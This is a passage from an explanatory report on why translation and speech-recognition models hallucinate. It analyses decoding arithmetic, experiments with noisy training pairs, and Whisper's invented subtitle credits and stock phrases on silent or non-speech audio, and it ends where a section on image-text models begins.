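| "Thank" | "you" 1.00 | "you" |
| "Thank you" | "for" 25/45 = 0.56, period 20/45 = 0.44 | "for" |
| "Thank you for" | "watching" 15/25 = 0.60, "your" 10/25 = 0.40 | "watching" |

The text then ends. Its total probability is 0.45 × 1 × 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.15. The empty transcript has a probability of 0.40 and "Thank you." has 0.20, yet greedy decoding returns "Thank you for watching" for every silent clip. This happens because three phrases that share a first word are together more common than the empty transcript, and greedy decoding never revises that first step.

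Changing 3% of the labels can remove a constant error or introduce one. If three of the 45 clips with a line of thanks had an empty transcript instead, the probabilities at the first step would be 0.43 for the end of the text and 0.42 for "Thank". Greedy decoding would then return the correct output every time.

Sampling returns the empty transcript in 40% of attempts, one of the three phrases in 45%, and one of the unrelated lines in 15%. It makes more varied errors than greedy decoding, but in this example it is right much more often.

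Beam search with room for two partial outputs keeps both "Thank" and the empty transcript after the first step. If the search ranks finished outputs by total probability, it returns the empty transcript, because no finished text that begins with "Thank" has a probability above 0.20. But total probability favors short texts, so many systems divide the logarithm of the probability by the number of tokens. If the marker for the end of the text counts as a token, the empty transcript scores −0.92/1 = −0.92 and "Thank you for watching" scores −1.90/5 = −0.38, so the wrong phrase scores higher. A beam wide enough to keep every possible first word could do even worse by finding an unrelated line of twelve words with a probability of 0.01, which scores −4.61/13 = −0.35. Dividing by length helps a translation system avoid cutting sentences short, but the correct output for silence is the shortest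 one.

Ott and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that beam search exaggerates majorities in the training data. They picked ten words in the target language, replaced each occurrence with one of two substitutes in a fixed ratio, and trained a translation model on the altered text. Sampled translations contained the two substitutes in about the same ratio as the training data, but beam search used the more common one too often.

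### Copied source sentences and wide beams

Some target sentences in translation data are largely copies of the source, and models reproduce this error more often when decoding with wider beams. Ott and colleagues found such copies in between 1.1% and 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets. They counted a target as a copy if at least half of the distinct words in the pair appeared on both sides. Their English-French model copied the source in 2.6% of cases with greedy decoding, 2.9% with a beam of five and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

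The model gave the first word of the source sentence a low probability, close to the share of copies in the training data, but after about three copied words it gave each further one a probability close to 1. A whole copy can therefore be more probable than a good translation. If the first word of a 20-word copy has a probability of 0.02 and each later word has 0.99, the copy has a probability of 0.017. A good translation of the same length with 0.8 per word has a probability of 0.012. Greedy decoding rejects the copy at the first word. A wide beam keeps it for a few steps, and from then on its probability relative to the good translation rises with each word.

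To test whether copies caused the damage, Ott and colleagues took a clean set of news translations and replaced a fixed share of the targets with copies. They measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. With 1% copies, the score for a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points. With 10%, the score fell by more than half for every beam size except greedy decoding (a beam of 1). In the original data, removing badly matched pairs and blocking copied outputs largely prevented the loss of quality with wide beams.

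Copies also show how a model can deviate from the frequencies in its data. When few of the targets were copies, the model's samples contained fewer exact copies than the training data, but they also contained partial copies, which the data did not have. Exact and partial copies together made up about the same share of the samples as exact copies did of the training data. Ott and colleagues suspect that a neural network cannot easily give a high probability to one exact text and almost none to very similar texts. A model may therefore reproduce repeated errors with small variations.

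Similar arithmetic explains empty translations. Yoshida and colleagues found that as the source sentence gets longer, a translation model gives the empty output a lower probability, but the empty output is more often the most probable one. A long sentence has many more good translations than a short one, so the probability of each good translation falls faster than that of the empty output. When they searched only among outputs of a given length, the most probable one was nearly always fluent if that length was enough for a complete sentence.

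The silent clips thus call for a wider beam, and the copied sentences for a narrower one. On a silent clip, a wider beam finds the empty transcript even when a first word is slightly more likely than no words, at least if the search does not divide scores by length. In translation, a wider beam finds a copy that greedy decoding would have missed.

### Four shapes of bad pairs in translation

The most direct evidence on how the shape of the noise affects the output comes from Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*. They took 160,000 German-English sentence pairs and added 21,000 bad ones, about 12% of the total. In each bad pair, the target was a real sentence that had nothing to do with the source. The four versions of the experiment differed only in what was repeated:

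| Noise | Sources | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Unique-unique | 21,000 different sentences | 21,000 different sentences |
| Unique-repeated | 21,000 different sentences | 21 sentences, 1,000 times each |
| Repeated-unique | 21 sentences, 1,000 times each | 21,000 different sentences |
| Repeated-repeated | 21 sentences, 1,000 times each | One fixed wrong sentence for each source |

They trained a 42-million-parameter model on each mixture and another on the clean pairs alone, then did the same for English to German. To look for hallucinations, they had every model translate the 21 source sentences from the repeated sets and checked the results by hand. The models trained on repeated sources had seen these sentences with wrong targets, while the models trained on unique sources had not seen them.

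The following table converts the reported percentages into numbers of sentences. A loop is an output that keeps repeating the same few words.

| Noise | German-English: BLEU on the regular test | German-English: hallucinations in 21 sentences | English-German: BLEU on the regular test | English-German: hallucinations in 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.65 | 0 | 28.33 | 0 |
| Unique-unique | 33.75 | 7 | 28.61 | 3 |
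| Unique-repeated | 33.26 | 9 (8 exact copies of training targets, 1 loop) | 27.93 | 2 (both exact copies) |
| Repeated-unique | 34.03 | 16 loops | 28.67 | 10 loops |
| Repeated-repeated | 33.89 | All 21 planted targets reproduced | 28.54 | All 21 planted targets reproduced |

One of the German sentences describes an unpleasant situation that the speaker wants to avoid in future. The clean model translated it correctly. The model trained with unique-repeated noise produced a sentence about a football player who had never experienced such a victory. With repeated-unique noise, the output began "the us, for example, has been in the past two decades" and continued similarly.

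These results fit the idea that a model reproduces the average of its targets. In the repeated-unique set, each source has 1,000 unrelated targets, so no target sentence accounts for more than 0.1% of them. Decoding therefore picks words that are common at each step, and a chain of common words soon starts to repeat. In the repeated-repeated set, each source always has the same wrong target. The model can learn these 21 pairs as exceptions, and it makes the error only on those sources. In the unique-repeated set, the sources are all different but the targets recur, and the model also produces the wrong targets as translations of sentences it has never seen.

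Scattered errors, as in the unique-unique noise, can do harm too. Raunak and colleagues also compared the models' outputs for the 21 German sentences with correct translations. The BLEU score was 20.6 for the clean model, 12.9 for the model with unique-unique noise and 12.8 for the one with unique-repeated noise. The two kinds of noise lowered the score about equally, but only the unique-repeated model reproduced its noisy targets word for word. The unique-unique model wrote other fluent sentences, such as a remark that the United States was not alone.

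Almost none of this showed up in the regular test. All the noisy models scored within 0.4 BLEU of the clean one, and three of the four scored slightly higher in both directions. This is probably because the bad pairs came from a different collection than the clean training pairs and the test sentences. The model could learn that one kind of sentence has unreliable translations without translating the other kind any worse.

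The hallucination percentages are based on 21 sentences, so a single sentence changes them by almost five points. The 42.85% rate for unique-repeated noise is 9 sentences, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 66%. The 9.52% rate in the other translation direction is 2 sentences, compatible with about 1% to 30%. The difference between 16 loops and none is too large to be due to chance. But we can't tell from these data whether unique-repeated noise causes more hallucinations than unique-unique noise, especially since the order reverses between translation directions. Unique-repeated noise did, however, multiply the most when the models generated training data for other models.

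### The same experiment with speech

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, applied the same four shapes to speech recognition. They started with 360 hours of LibriSpeech, about 104,000 recordings, and added 10,000 with mismatched transcripts. They call this the 8% condition, and they doubled the number for a 16% condition. The average word error rates on four test sets in the 8% condition were:

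| Noise | Average WER |
|---|---|
| None | 11.4% |
| Repeated-unique | 12.2% |
| Unique-unique | 13.9% |
| Repeated-repeated | 15.4% |
| Unique-repeated | 27.4% |

Pairing unique recordings with repeated transcripts more than doubled the error rate, whereas the same kind of noise lowered the translation models' scores by only 0.4 BLEU. In most of the errors, the model output one of the planted transcripts. These errors resemble those in the translation experiment.

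The difference may be partly due to how similar the bad pairs were to the test data. If the mislabeled recordings were audiobook speech like the rest, as they probably were, the model could not have learned to limit the damage to one kind of input. WER also rose by about 23 percentage points on the two test sets with difficult recordings, but by only about 9 on the two with clear speech. When a recording is unclear, the probability is spread over several plausible transcripts, so a line that the model has seen many times can more easily become the most probable output.

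Frieske and Shi classified about 8% of the unique-repeated model's outputs as hallucinations. If every word in those outputs was wrong, they would explain roughly half of the 16 additional points. The rest must come from ordinary mistakes, from planted lines longer than the speech they replaced, or from hallucinations that the classification missed. It could have missed some because it was automatic. It flagged outputs with a high WER, little similarity in meaning to the correct transcript, and wording that a language model scored as plausible, using thresholds that the researchers chose by inspecting the results.

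The models differed more clearly with 16% noise in the training data. The unique-unique model hallucinated more often when one second of loud random noise preceded the speech. This weakness barely showed in its WER, and most of the invented text did not come from the training transcripts. The repeated-repeated model tended to produce loops. In the translation experiment, loops came mainly from repeated sources with unique targets, so the link between loops and that type of noise did not carry over to speech, although the link between repeated targets and copied output did.

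### Competing explanations

An older explanation for hallucination focuses on the decoder, the part of the model that writes the output, rather than on bad pairs. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) showed that many common translation models could be made to produce output unrelated to the source. They found signs of this in the stability of the decoder and in the attention weights, which determine how much each source word influences each output word.

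Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, suggest how a decoder's output might come to depend less on the source. During training, a model always continues from the correct previous words. In use, it continues from its own output, which may be wrong, and it has not been trained to recover from mistakes. They trained a model on medical texts, tested it on other subjects, and compared the probability of the correct translation with that of an unrelated medical sentence. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few words. After that the two were about equal, so a translation that started wrongly was penalized very little for its later words. Hallucinations became more frequent with wider beams, rising from 27% with greedy decoding to 39% with a beam of 50, which resembles the pattern with copied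 sentences.

In a simple version of the decoder account, a hallucinating model relies on its own previous words and neglects the source. To test this, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, added misspellings, capital letters or extra words to English sentences and collected about 2,200 cases in which the Chinese translation changed completely. They then calculated how much each word contributed to the output. The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the normal translations, but in the hallucinations its contribution came from a few source words and stayed the same from one output word to the next. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) instead connects hallucination with poor representations of the source words and with fragile attention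 between source and output.

These studies describe how a model stops relying on its input, but not where the replacement text comes from. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, a few misspellings in a sentence about American voters abroad led the model to output a statement that administrators may keep or delete any comments under their jurisdiction. This reads like the rules of a web forum, a kind of text that recurs on many pages. The researchers did not search the training data for it, so its origin is unconfirmed.

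There is strong evidence that unfamiliar input triggers hallucinations. Wang and Sennrich's medical model hallucinated in 33% to 35% of its translations on new subjects, compared with 1% to 2% on medical text, although no one had planted errors in its training data. Asked to translate a verse about people who deny the truth, it produced "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning from a medicine leaflet. A correct, common target from the training data can therefore become a hallucination when the input gives the model too little information. This can happen without bad pairs, but if bad pairs are common among similar inputs, they determine what the model falls back on.

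The third candidate is memorization. Raunak and colleagues tested it by training ten models on random subsets of their clean data. They called a pair memorized if models that had trained on it translated it much better than models that had not. They then placed one of 30 common words in front of each source sentence in the 100 most memorized pairs and 100 random ones. The extra word made the translation collapse for 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the random ones. Many of the memorized sentences were odd, such as a list of the powers of two. When the researchers measured memorization by whether the whole output matched the target exactly, the counts were 8 memorized sentences and 4 random ones, so the size of the effect depends heavily on how memorization is defined.

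Memorization explains why models break down when a memorized sentence is altered. A phrase that a model repeats over silence is not memorized in Feldman's sense. The planted-noise experiments explain it better, because adding repeated targets to the training data led models to produce repeated outputs on new inputs.

It is less clear how much everyday hallucination has this origin. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) studied a German-English model without planting errors or altering inputs. Professional translators examined 3,415 suspicious translations and found 294 hallucinations. Some sound like stock phrases. A sentence about the view from hotel windows became "The staff were very friendly and helpful", and a complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm became a description of a hotel near the station. But only 10 of the 294 were caught by a check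 for translations that the model had also given to other source sentences. The check covers only exact repeats among the lowest-scoring 1% of translations, so it misses variations on a phrase. Still, word-for-word repetition seems to explain only a small part of the hallucinations in a translation model with fairly clean inputs.

### False statements that follow from clean data

Some false output would appear even if every training text were true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive this from a comparison with an easier task, which is to decide whether a given statement is valid. Half of the test statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are random falsehoods. Any language model can do this task if it accepts every statement whose probability is above a cutoff. The share of false statements that the model generates is then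 at least

2 × (error rate on the easier task) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of possible false ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the difference between the share of generated statements and the share of training statements to which the model assigns a probability above the cutoff, 1/E. Log loss pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss by scaling those probabilities up or down. So if nothing distinguishes true statements from false ones, a model that fits its data well has to generate some false ones.

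Birthdays are a good example because a birthday can't be inferred from a name, and there are 364 wrong dates for every correct one. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears exactly once. This share indicates how many other people never appear at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. According to Kalai and colleagues, the model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The precise bound also subtracts terms that shrink as the data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is about 8% with a million training examples and about 18% with 100 million.

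The bound applies to models trained on text, before developers adjust them further. Other systems can avoid false statements. For example, a program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" never states a falsehood, but it is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

Unlike a repeated line of thanks, these errors vary, because nothing in the data favors one particular wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. If the training data had contained the same wrong date on many pages, the model would probably have repeated it. Kalai and colleagues treat such copied mistakes as a separate cause of error, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out", and offer no theorem for them.

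An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, defines hallucination in a way that excludes copied mistakes. *Innovation* (2026) explains that this version counts any statement that occurs in the distribution of training documents as a fact, whether or not it is true. By the same standard, a line of thanks paired with a silent clip in the training data would be a fact, and a speech recognizer that reproduced it would not be hallucinating.

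## Subtitle credits and invented sentences in speech recognition

When Frieske and Shi paired thousands of training recordings with the same few false transcripts, their speech recognizer produced those transcripts for other recordings too. Outsiders can't check Whisper's training pairs because OpenAI has not published them. The evidence about Whisper comes from OpenAI's description of its pipeline and from tests of the model's output when nobody speaks.

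### How a credit could pass Whisper's filters

Radford and colleagues trained on 30-second segments of audio, so a video that ends with half a minute of music and a subtitler's credit produces a training example that pairs the music with the credit. They barely standardized the transcripts, so the credit would have stayed in the target text as the subtitler typed it.

They filtered the data for other faults. They do not discuss credits, so the last column of this table is an inference from how each filter works.

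| Filter | What it targets | Why a credit would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of machine transcription | Text in a single case or without commas | A person typed it with normal capitals |
| Language check | Recordings whose transcript is in another language | It is usually in the language of the other subtitles |
| Removal of near-duplicates | Transcripts that closely resemble one another | One shared line does not make two long transcripts alike |
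| Inspection of bad sources | Large sources on which a first model made many errors | It adds only a few words to a long transcript |

A five-word credit in a 3,000-word transcript raises the error rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. If the first model had already learned to write the credit over closing music, its output would have matched the transcript and counted as correct.

Whisper's data also contained segments without speech, for which the correct target was a special no-speech token. Radford and colleagues used only a sample of these segments, which may have made the model more likely to output credits. Suppose that 1,000 videos end in music, 900 without any text and 100 with the same credit. If training uses all 100 credits but only one in ten of the other endings, the training data contains 100 credits and 90 no-speech tokens for these endings, so the credit becomes the most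 probable output. The real sampling rate is unpublished, as is the method for deciding which segments had no speech. If segments were classified as having no speech because they lacked subtitle text, a segment with music and a credit would have counted as speech.

The software also uses the no-speech token during transcription. It discards a segment's text if the token's probability is above 0.6 and the average log probability of the written tokens is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability under 37%. Radford and colleagues added the second condition because the first was not reliable enough alone. However, the second condition easily lets stock phrases through. In the earlier example with 100 silent clips, "Thank you for watching" averaged −0.38 per token, so the software would keep it even if the no-speech token had a probability of 0.99. Improbable nonsense would fall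 below −1 and be discarded, so the safeguard works better against scattered errors than against repeated ones.

Errors can also spread through a transcript, because Whisper transcribes long recordings one 30-second window at a time and its decoder usually receives the previous window's text as context. Radford and colleagues warn that a bad transcript in one window can harm the next. They also report that larger models steadily got better at telling similar-sounding words apart, but that repetition loops and text unrelated to the audio were harder to reduce.

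### Two errors that OpenAI traced to its data

OpenAI's researchers, who could look at the training data, linked two other errors to it. One is that early Whisper models guessed speakers' names, because they had been trained on transcripts that included names. Radford and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the models on transcripts without speaker names, and the guessing stopped. This is the closest thing to an experiment on Whisper's own data, because the behavior changed when the transcripts did.

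The other error was in the Welsh translation data. Whisper can translate speech into English, and its training data seemed to contain 9,000 hours of Welsh speech with English text, the fourth-largest amount for any language. Yet its translations from Welsh scored only 13 BLEU. Most of the "Welsh" turned out to be English speech with English captions. The language detector had systematically misidentified the speech as Welsh, and the pipeline treated any non-English speech paired with English text as a translation.

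### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

The largest count of Whisper's inventions comes from Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*. They took four sound collections, removed everything tagged as speech, singing or music, and added artificial noise and silence, which left them with 301,317 files. They then ran Whisper large-v3, the third version of the largest model, with greedy decoding and the language set to English. It wrote letters or numbers for 121,378 files, or 40.3%. These were some of the most common or most telling outputs:

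| Text | Share of all invented outputs |
|---|---|
| "thank you" | 24.76% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.32% |
| "so" | 3.80% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.58% |
| "the" | 2.50% |
| "you" | 2.24% |
| "meow" | 0.48% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.46% |
| "subtitles by steamteamextra" | 0.03% |
| "hello everyone welcome to my channel" | 0.02% |

Two phrases make up 35% of the outputs, and texts that occurred more than once make up 67%. The other third is about 40,000 texts that each occurred once, so Whisper makes scattered errors as well as repeated ones. The subtitle credits that made the problem famous are rare in English. The Amara credit appeared for roughly 560 files, while lines thanking viewers for watching appeared for more than 15,000.

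Other languages have their own stock lines. The German credit that Healy quotes reads "Untertitelung des ZDF für funk, 2017", which names a broadcaster, its youth service and a year. A Romanian user got a reminder to like and subscribe. Writing about Indonesian recordings in the forum thread *Whisper API hallucinating on empty sections*, uanandaraja reports "sub by" followed by a name. Zolkepli adds a Russian line meaning "to be continued" and a Malay one thanking people for watching.

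Whisper also outputs such lines for speech it can't transcribe. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us About The Dependence Of The Large Models* reproduces Whisper's English output for a 2011 Ethiopian news broadcast in Amharic. The first large model's output repeats a request to subscribe to "my channel" for nearly 20 minutes. For long stretches, a new copy starts every 30 seconds, the length of Whisper's window. Large-v3's output includes an invitation to leave questions in the comments. Zolkepli measured a character error rate of 181% for large-v3 on Amharic, so an Amharic sentence may carry hardly more usable information for this model than music does.

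How often Whisper invents text depends more on the length of a clip than on the kind of sound. Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 files to fixed lengths, and Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the clips at 1 second, 11.6% at 10 seconds, 27.4% at 20 seconds and 62.3% at 30 seconds. Rates for broad categories such as animals, nature and objects ranged only from 31% to 49%. At 1 and 30 seconds, about 84% of the invented texts were among the 30 most common ones, compared with 47% at 10 and 20 seconds. The same sound also led to different text at different lengths, so Whisper was mostly not mishearing a particular noise as a particular phrase.

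In another experiment, they added sounds or silence before and after short recordings of speech that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They then searched the output for loops and for phrases from a list of those Whisper is known to invent. One second of added sound caused such errors in 0.3% of recordings, and 30 seconds caused them in 44.5%. About 11.5% of the transcripts contained a listed phrase with added silence, compared with 4.6% with added sounds. The added sounds mostly caused loops.

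When the sounds did not overlap the speech, widening the beam raised the share of transcripts with these errors from 19.5% with greedy decoding to 28.2% with a beam of five. Multiplying these rates by the reported share of each error type shows that loops stayed at about 15% of transcripts, while stock phrases rose from about 5% to 15%. The earlier arithmetic for silent clips predicts this if the search divides scores by length, but Barański and colleagues did not test that explanation.

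### Why published rates differ

Zolkepli's benchmark from September 2026 gives much higher rates for the same model. It tests three OpenAI models on clips without speech, including "room tone", the faint background sound of an empty room. Large-v3-turbo is a faster variant of large-v3 with 4 decoder layers instead of 32. The figures are the shares of clips for which each model wrote words:

| Audio | Clips | large-v2 | large-v3 | large-v3-turbo |
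|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room tone | 42 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 59.5% |
| Music | 600 | 98.7% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| Other sounds | 1,168 | 98.8% | 89.9% | 80.7% |

Large-v3 and turbo differ by only one clip on room tone. Some of the music may contain singing. The row for other sounds is the most reliable because its source labels the clips as free of voices.

Studies disagree partly because they count different things. Every model in the table produced some output for every clip, even if only a full stop, so a study that counts any output would report 100% where Zolkepli reports 61.9%. Barański and colleagues likewise ignored outputs that contained only punctuation.

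Decoding safeguards also affect how often Whisper invents text. *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) reports that large-v3 produced text for 99.97% of the clips in UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 short city sounds. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08% for the same model and collection with the no-speech filter on. Zolkepli disabled the software's usual retries of doubtful segments with other settings, and points out that some popular software for serving the model omits Whisper's safeguards altogether.

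Even with identical settings, the choice of audio changes the result. In Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala's tests, large-v3 produced text for 44.25% of clips in ESC-50, another set of everyday sounds, just over half its rate on UrbanSound8K. The smaller models they tested did better on both sets. On UrbanSound8K, the small model produced text for 12.33% of clips and the medium model for 14.52%. Large-v3 may do worse because of its size, but OpenAI also trained it on labels from the second version of Whisper, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

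The same issue affects anyone looking for the problem in ordinary speech collections. Zolkepli ran large-v3 on clips from seven sources and kept those on which it clearly failed, either by repeating one token at least six times in a row or by writing words where a separate voice detector found no speech.

| Collection | Content | Share of clips with a clear failure |
|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube clips with heavy background sound | 54.70% |
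| AMI | Meetings recorded with distant microphones | 2.94% |
| GigaSpeech | Podcasts and YouTube, cut to the speech | 0.41% |
| Earnings-22 | Conference calls | 0.39% |
| People's Speech, noisy part | Clean audio with unreliable transcripts | 0.11% |
| VoxPopuli | Parliamentary speeches | 0.05% |
| People's Speech, clean part | Curated read speech | 0.01% |

GigaSpeech and AudioSet both draw on YouTube, but GigaSpeech's clips are cut to the parts where someone speaks. Zolkepli concludes that this cutting removes the audio on which Whisper fails. It probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AudioSet is a collection of sound events and has far more clips without speech to begin with. Still, a developer who tests only on speech-aligned clips would see a failure in one clip in 240, or even one in 8,000, and might think the problem negligible.

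Zolkepli also reports that the three OpenAI models wrote words for all of 4,421 real recordings in which the voice detector found no speech. This result was nearly guaranteed for large-v3, because Zolkepli had chosen the recordings largely for that model's failures. The failures of large-v2 and turbo are more informative. For large-v3, 53.6% of the outputs exactly matched entries in a list of 40,891 known inventions, and for turbo, 72.1% did. These percentages overstate how limited Whisper's range of inventions is, because most of the list comes from Barański and colleagues' tally, which also used large-v3 on AudioSet clips.

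### Invented sentences in interviews

Most recordings that people transcribe contain speech with pauses. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues studied interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. They cut nearly 40 hours of audio into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each and ran them through OpenAI's Whisper service once in April and once in May 2023. They then hand-checked the segments whose two transcripts differed by several words and contained more text than the speaker had said.

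Whisper invented text for 187 segments, or 1.4%. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group. When the researchers matched the two groups by age, education and other traits, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Pauses are the likely link between aphasia and invented text. On average, 41% of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% in the control group, and a larger share without voice was associated with more inventions in a statistical model. But within each group, segments with inventions had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia), so pauses are a weak predictor for any single segment.

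The researchers classed 38% of the invented passages as harmful. Violence, sexual content or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and false authority, such as the voice of a video host or a link to a website, in 8%. When one speaker retelling Cinderella broke off after the dance with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" When another described calling the fire department to rescue a father and a cat, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller". In PBS's *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*, Associated Press reporter Garance Burke describes similar inventions, including wrong words for diagnoses, and concern about using the tool in hospitals.

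Few of these passages resemble the stock phrases that Barański and colleagues counted, partly because Koenecke and colleagues looked for text that changed between two runs. They would have missed any phrase that Whisper added both times, and they note that this makes their total an undercount. The method also biases the sample against repeated phrases, so the 8% for false authority is probably too low.

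Whisper's retry procedure may explain why the text changed. The software described by Radford and colleagues first chooses the most probable tokens. If their average log probability is below −1 or the text is too repetitive, it tries again with random sampling, which becomes more random with each attempt. A low-probability passage could therefore come out differently each time, while a stock phrase with high probability would stay the same. Barański and colleagues turned this randomness off.

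OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023, and in December it still invented text for only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance can't explain the drop, because Whisper had invented text for 125 of the 187 in both earlier runs. Transcription services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI invented nothing comparable for the same segments. But the researchers had chosen these segments because Whisper failed on them, so the result does not show how often the other services fail on audio that is difficult for them.

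### The part of the decoder involved

Wang and colleagues looked for the parts of large-v3 that produce text when there is no speech. Each layer of its decoder has 20 self-attention heads, units that determine how much each word already written influences the next one. They switched off heads by number and repeated the test on UrbanSound8K. Switching off head 1 lowered the rate of invented text more than switching off any other single head. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered the rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on clear audiobook recordings from 2.12% to 3.57%.

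The behavior is less localized than this result's frequent summary, "3 of 20 heads cause most of the hallucinations", suggests. When Wang and colleagues later fine-tuned the model, they changed heads 1, 6 and 11 in each of the decoder's layers. If the masking worked the same way, it removed 96 of 640 heads. The numbering is also arbitrary, since head 1 in one layer has no special connection to head 1 in the next. Nor are the effects of masking additive. Masking heads 1 and 11 together gave a higher hallucination rate (70.03%) than masking head 1 alone, and masking head 0 in addition to the three raised the rate from 24.10% to 28.91%.

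The finding also concerns credits only indirectly. Before any masking, 55.2% of the clips were transcribed as the single word "so", and only 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. Most of the improvement may therefore come from removing that one word. Zolkepli's fine-tuning experiments suggest that other parts of the decoder matter as well. In all 15 comparisons on the full training mix, the model became better at producing no text when training changed both the attention heads and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately.

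A comparison with another type of recognizer supports the idea that the decoder contributes to invented text. Wang and colleagues tested a CTC model on the same city sounds, and it produced text for 13.52% of clips. A CTC model assigns a piece of text or a blank to each short slice of audio and does not build on the words it has already written. The two models were also trained on different data, so the decoder may not account for the whole difference.

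### How strong the link to subtitles is

The wording of the phrases is good evidence that subtitles were in the training data. A decoder that merely fell back on common English would write words like "the" and "you", as Whisper often does, but not the Amara credit. Barański and colleagues scored the phrases with a simple language model of English, which rated the credit at least 40 billion times less probable than "the". Whisper still wrote the credit almost a fifth as often as "the". The German credit with its year and the Arabic one with a translator's name are hard to explain unless those lines, or very similar ones, were in the data.

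It is less certain that the credits accompanied silence or music in the training data. Healy quotes this explanation from a user who inferred it from the output, and no one outside OpenAI has seen the training pairs. Two results fit the explanation. In Barański and colleagues' tests, silence triggered stock phrases more often than other sounds did. The invented sentences are also mostly closing lines from videos. "Thanks for watching" was about 500 times as common as "hello everyone welcome to my channel", although many videos open with a greeting. This difference would be expected if greetings are usually spoken and closing lines more often appear over music. However, greetings also vary more in wording, which would make any single one rarer.

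The claim that the subtitles came from YouTube has less support. Koenecke and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe over a million hours of YouTube videos as training text for GPT-4, but this use of the finished model doesn't show what Whisper was trained on. The GDELT Project and many forum users infer the source from phrases such as "subscribe to my channel", but people also say this on other video sites.

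Subtitles do not explain every invented output. "So", "oh" and "meow" could be attempts to transcribe a sound, and a third of the outputs in the largest count appeared only once. The line "I'm not sure what I'm doing here", which has no obvious connection to subtitling, made up 0.54% of the outputs in that count, more than the Amara credit.

Models with public training recipes offer better evidence. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper large-v3-turbo that the Malaysian company Mesolitica had fine-tuned with a public recipe that includes non-speech audio. The fine-tuned model wrote words for 9.3% of the non-speech sounds, compared with 80.7% for the original, though it also left out much real speech. So the target text paired with non-speech audio in training can largely determine whether a model writes anything for such audio. But this fine-tuning would probably work whatever had caused the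 problem, so the result doesn't show what Whisper's original targets were.

NVIDIA has published the lists of 3,028 phrases in 23 languages that it uses to remove invented text from Granary, a speech collection labeled partly by Whisper. The lists confirm that Whisper produces stock phrases in large numbers when it labels audio, but they cover Whisper's output, not the subtitles it was trained on. The open English corpus that Ngo and colleagues built would allow a direct test of how credits in the training data affect a model. Researchers could count the credits attached to its silent segments, train one model with them and one without, and compare what the two models transcribe from silent audio.

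### Speech systems released in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems invent fewer sentences, but some still invent them. In *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025), OpenAI reports a test with background noise, pauses and silence. A transcription model from December 2025 produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than the second version of Whisper and about 70% fewer than earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models. These figures imply that the earlier GPT-4o-transcribe models produced about a third as many hallucinations as that version of Whisper. The announcement gives no absolute rates, so users can't tell from it how often to expect an invented sentence.

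Some general audio models, which answer questions about sounds as well as transcribing speech, also invent words. *MECAT* (2025), a benchmark for such models, lists several models' descriptions of the speech in two clips that contained none. MiMo-Audio-Instruct reported a man saying "Thank you" in one clip. Two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni reported speech in both, and each described one clip as someone saying "you". Qwen3-Omni-Flash and the 2.5 versions of Google's Gemini correctly reported no speech in either. Two clips are far too few to estimate a rate, and asking a model to describe speech may encourage it to report some. But "thank you" and "you" are also among the phrases Whisper most often invents.

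OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (July 2026) presents another generation of models. It advises developers to test how their application handles empty audio before they switch, but gives no error rate for it. Many applications will stay with Whisper for now. Zolkepli counts about 4.6 million downloads of Whisper large-v3 a month, eight times as many as its nearest open competitor, and OpenAI advises developers to keep Whisper if they need ready-made subtitle files.

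## Mismatched captions and printed text in image-text matching models

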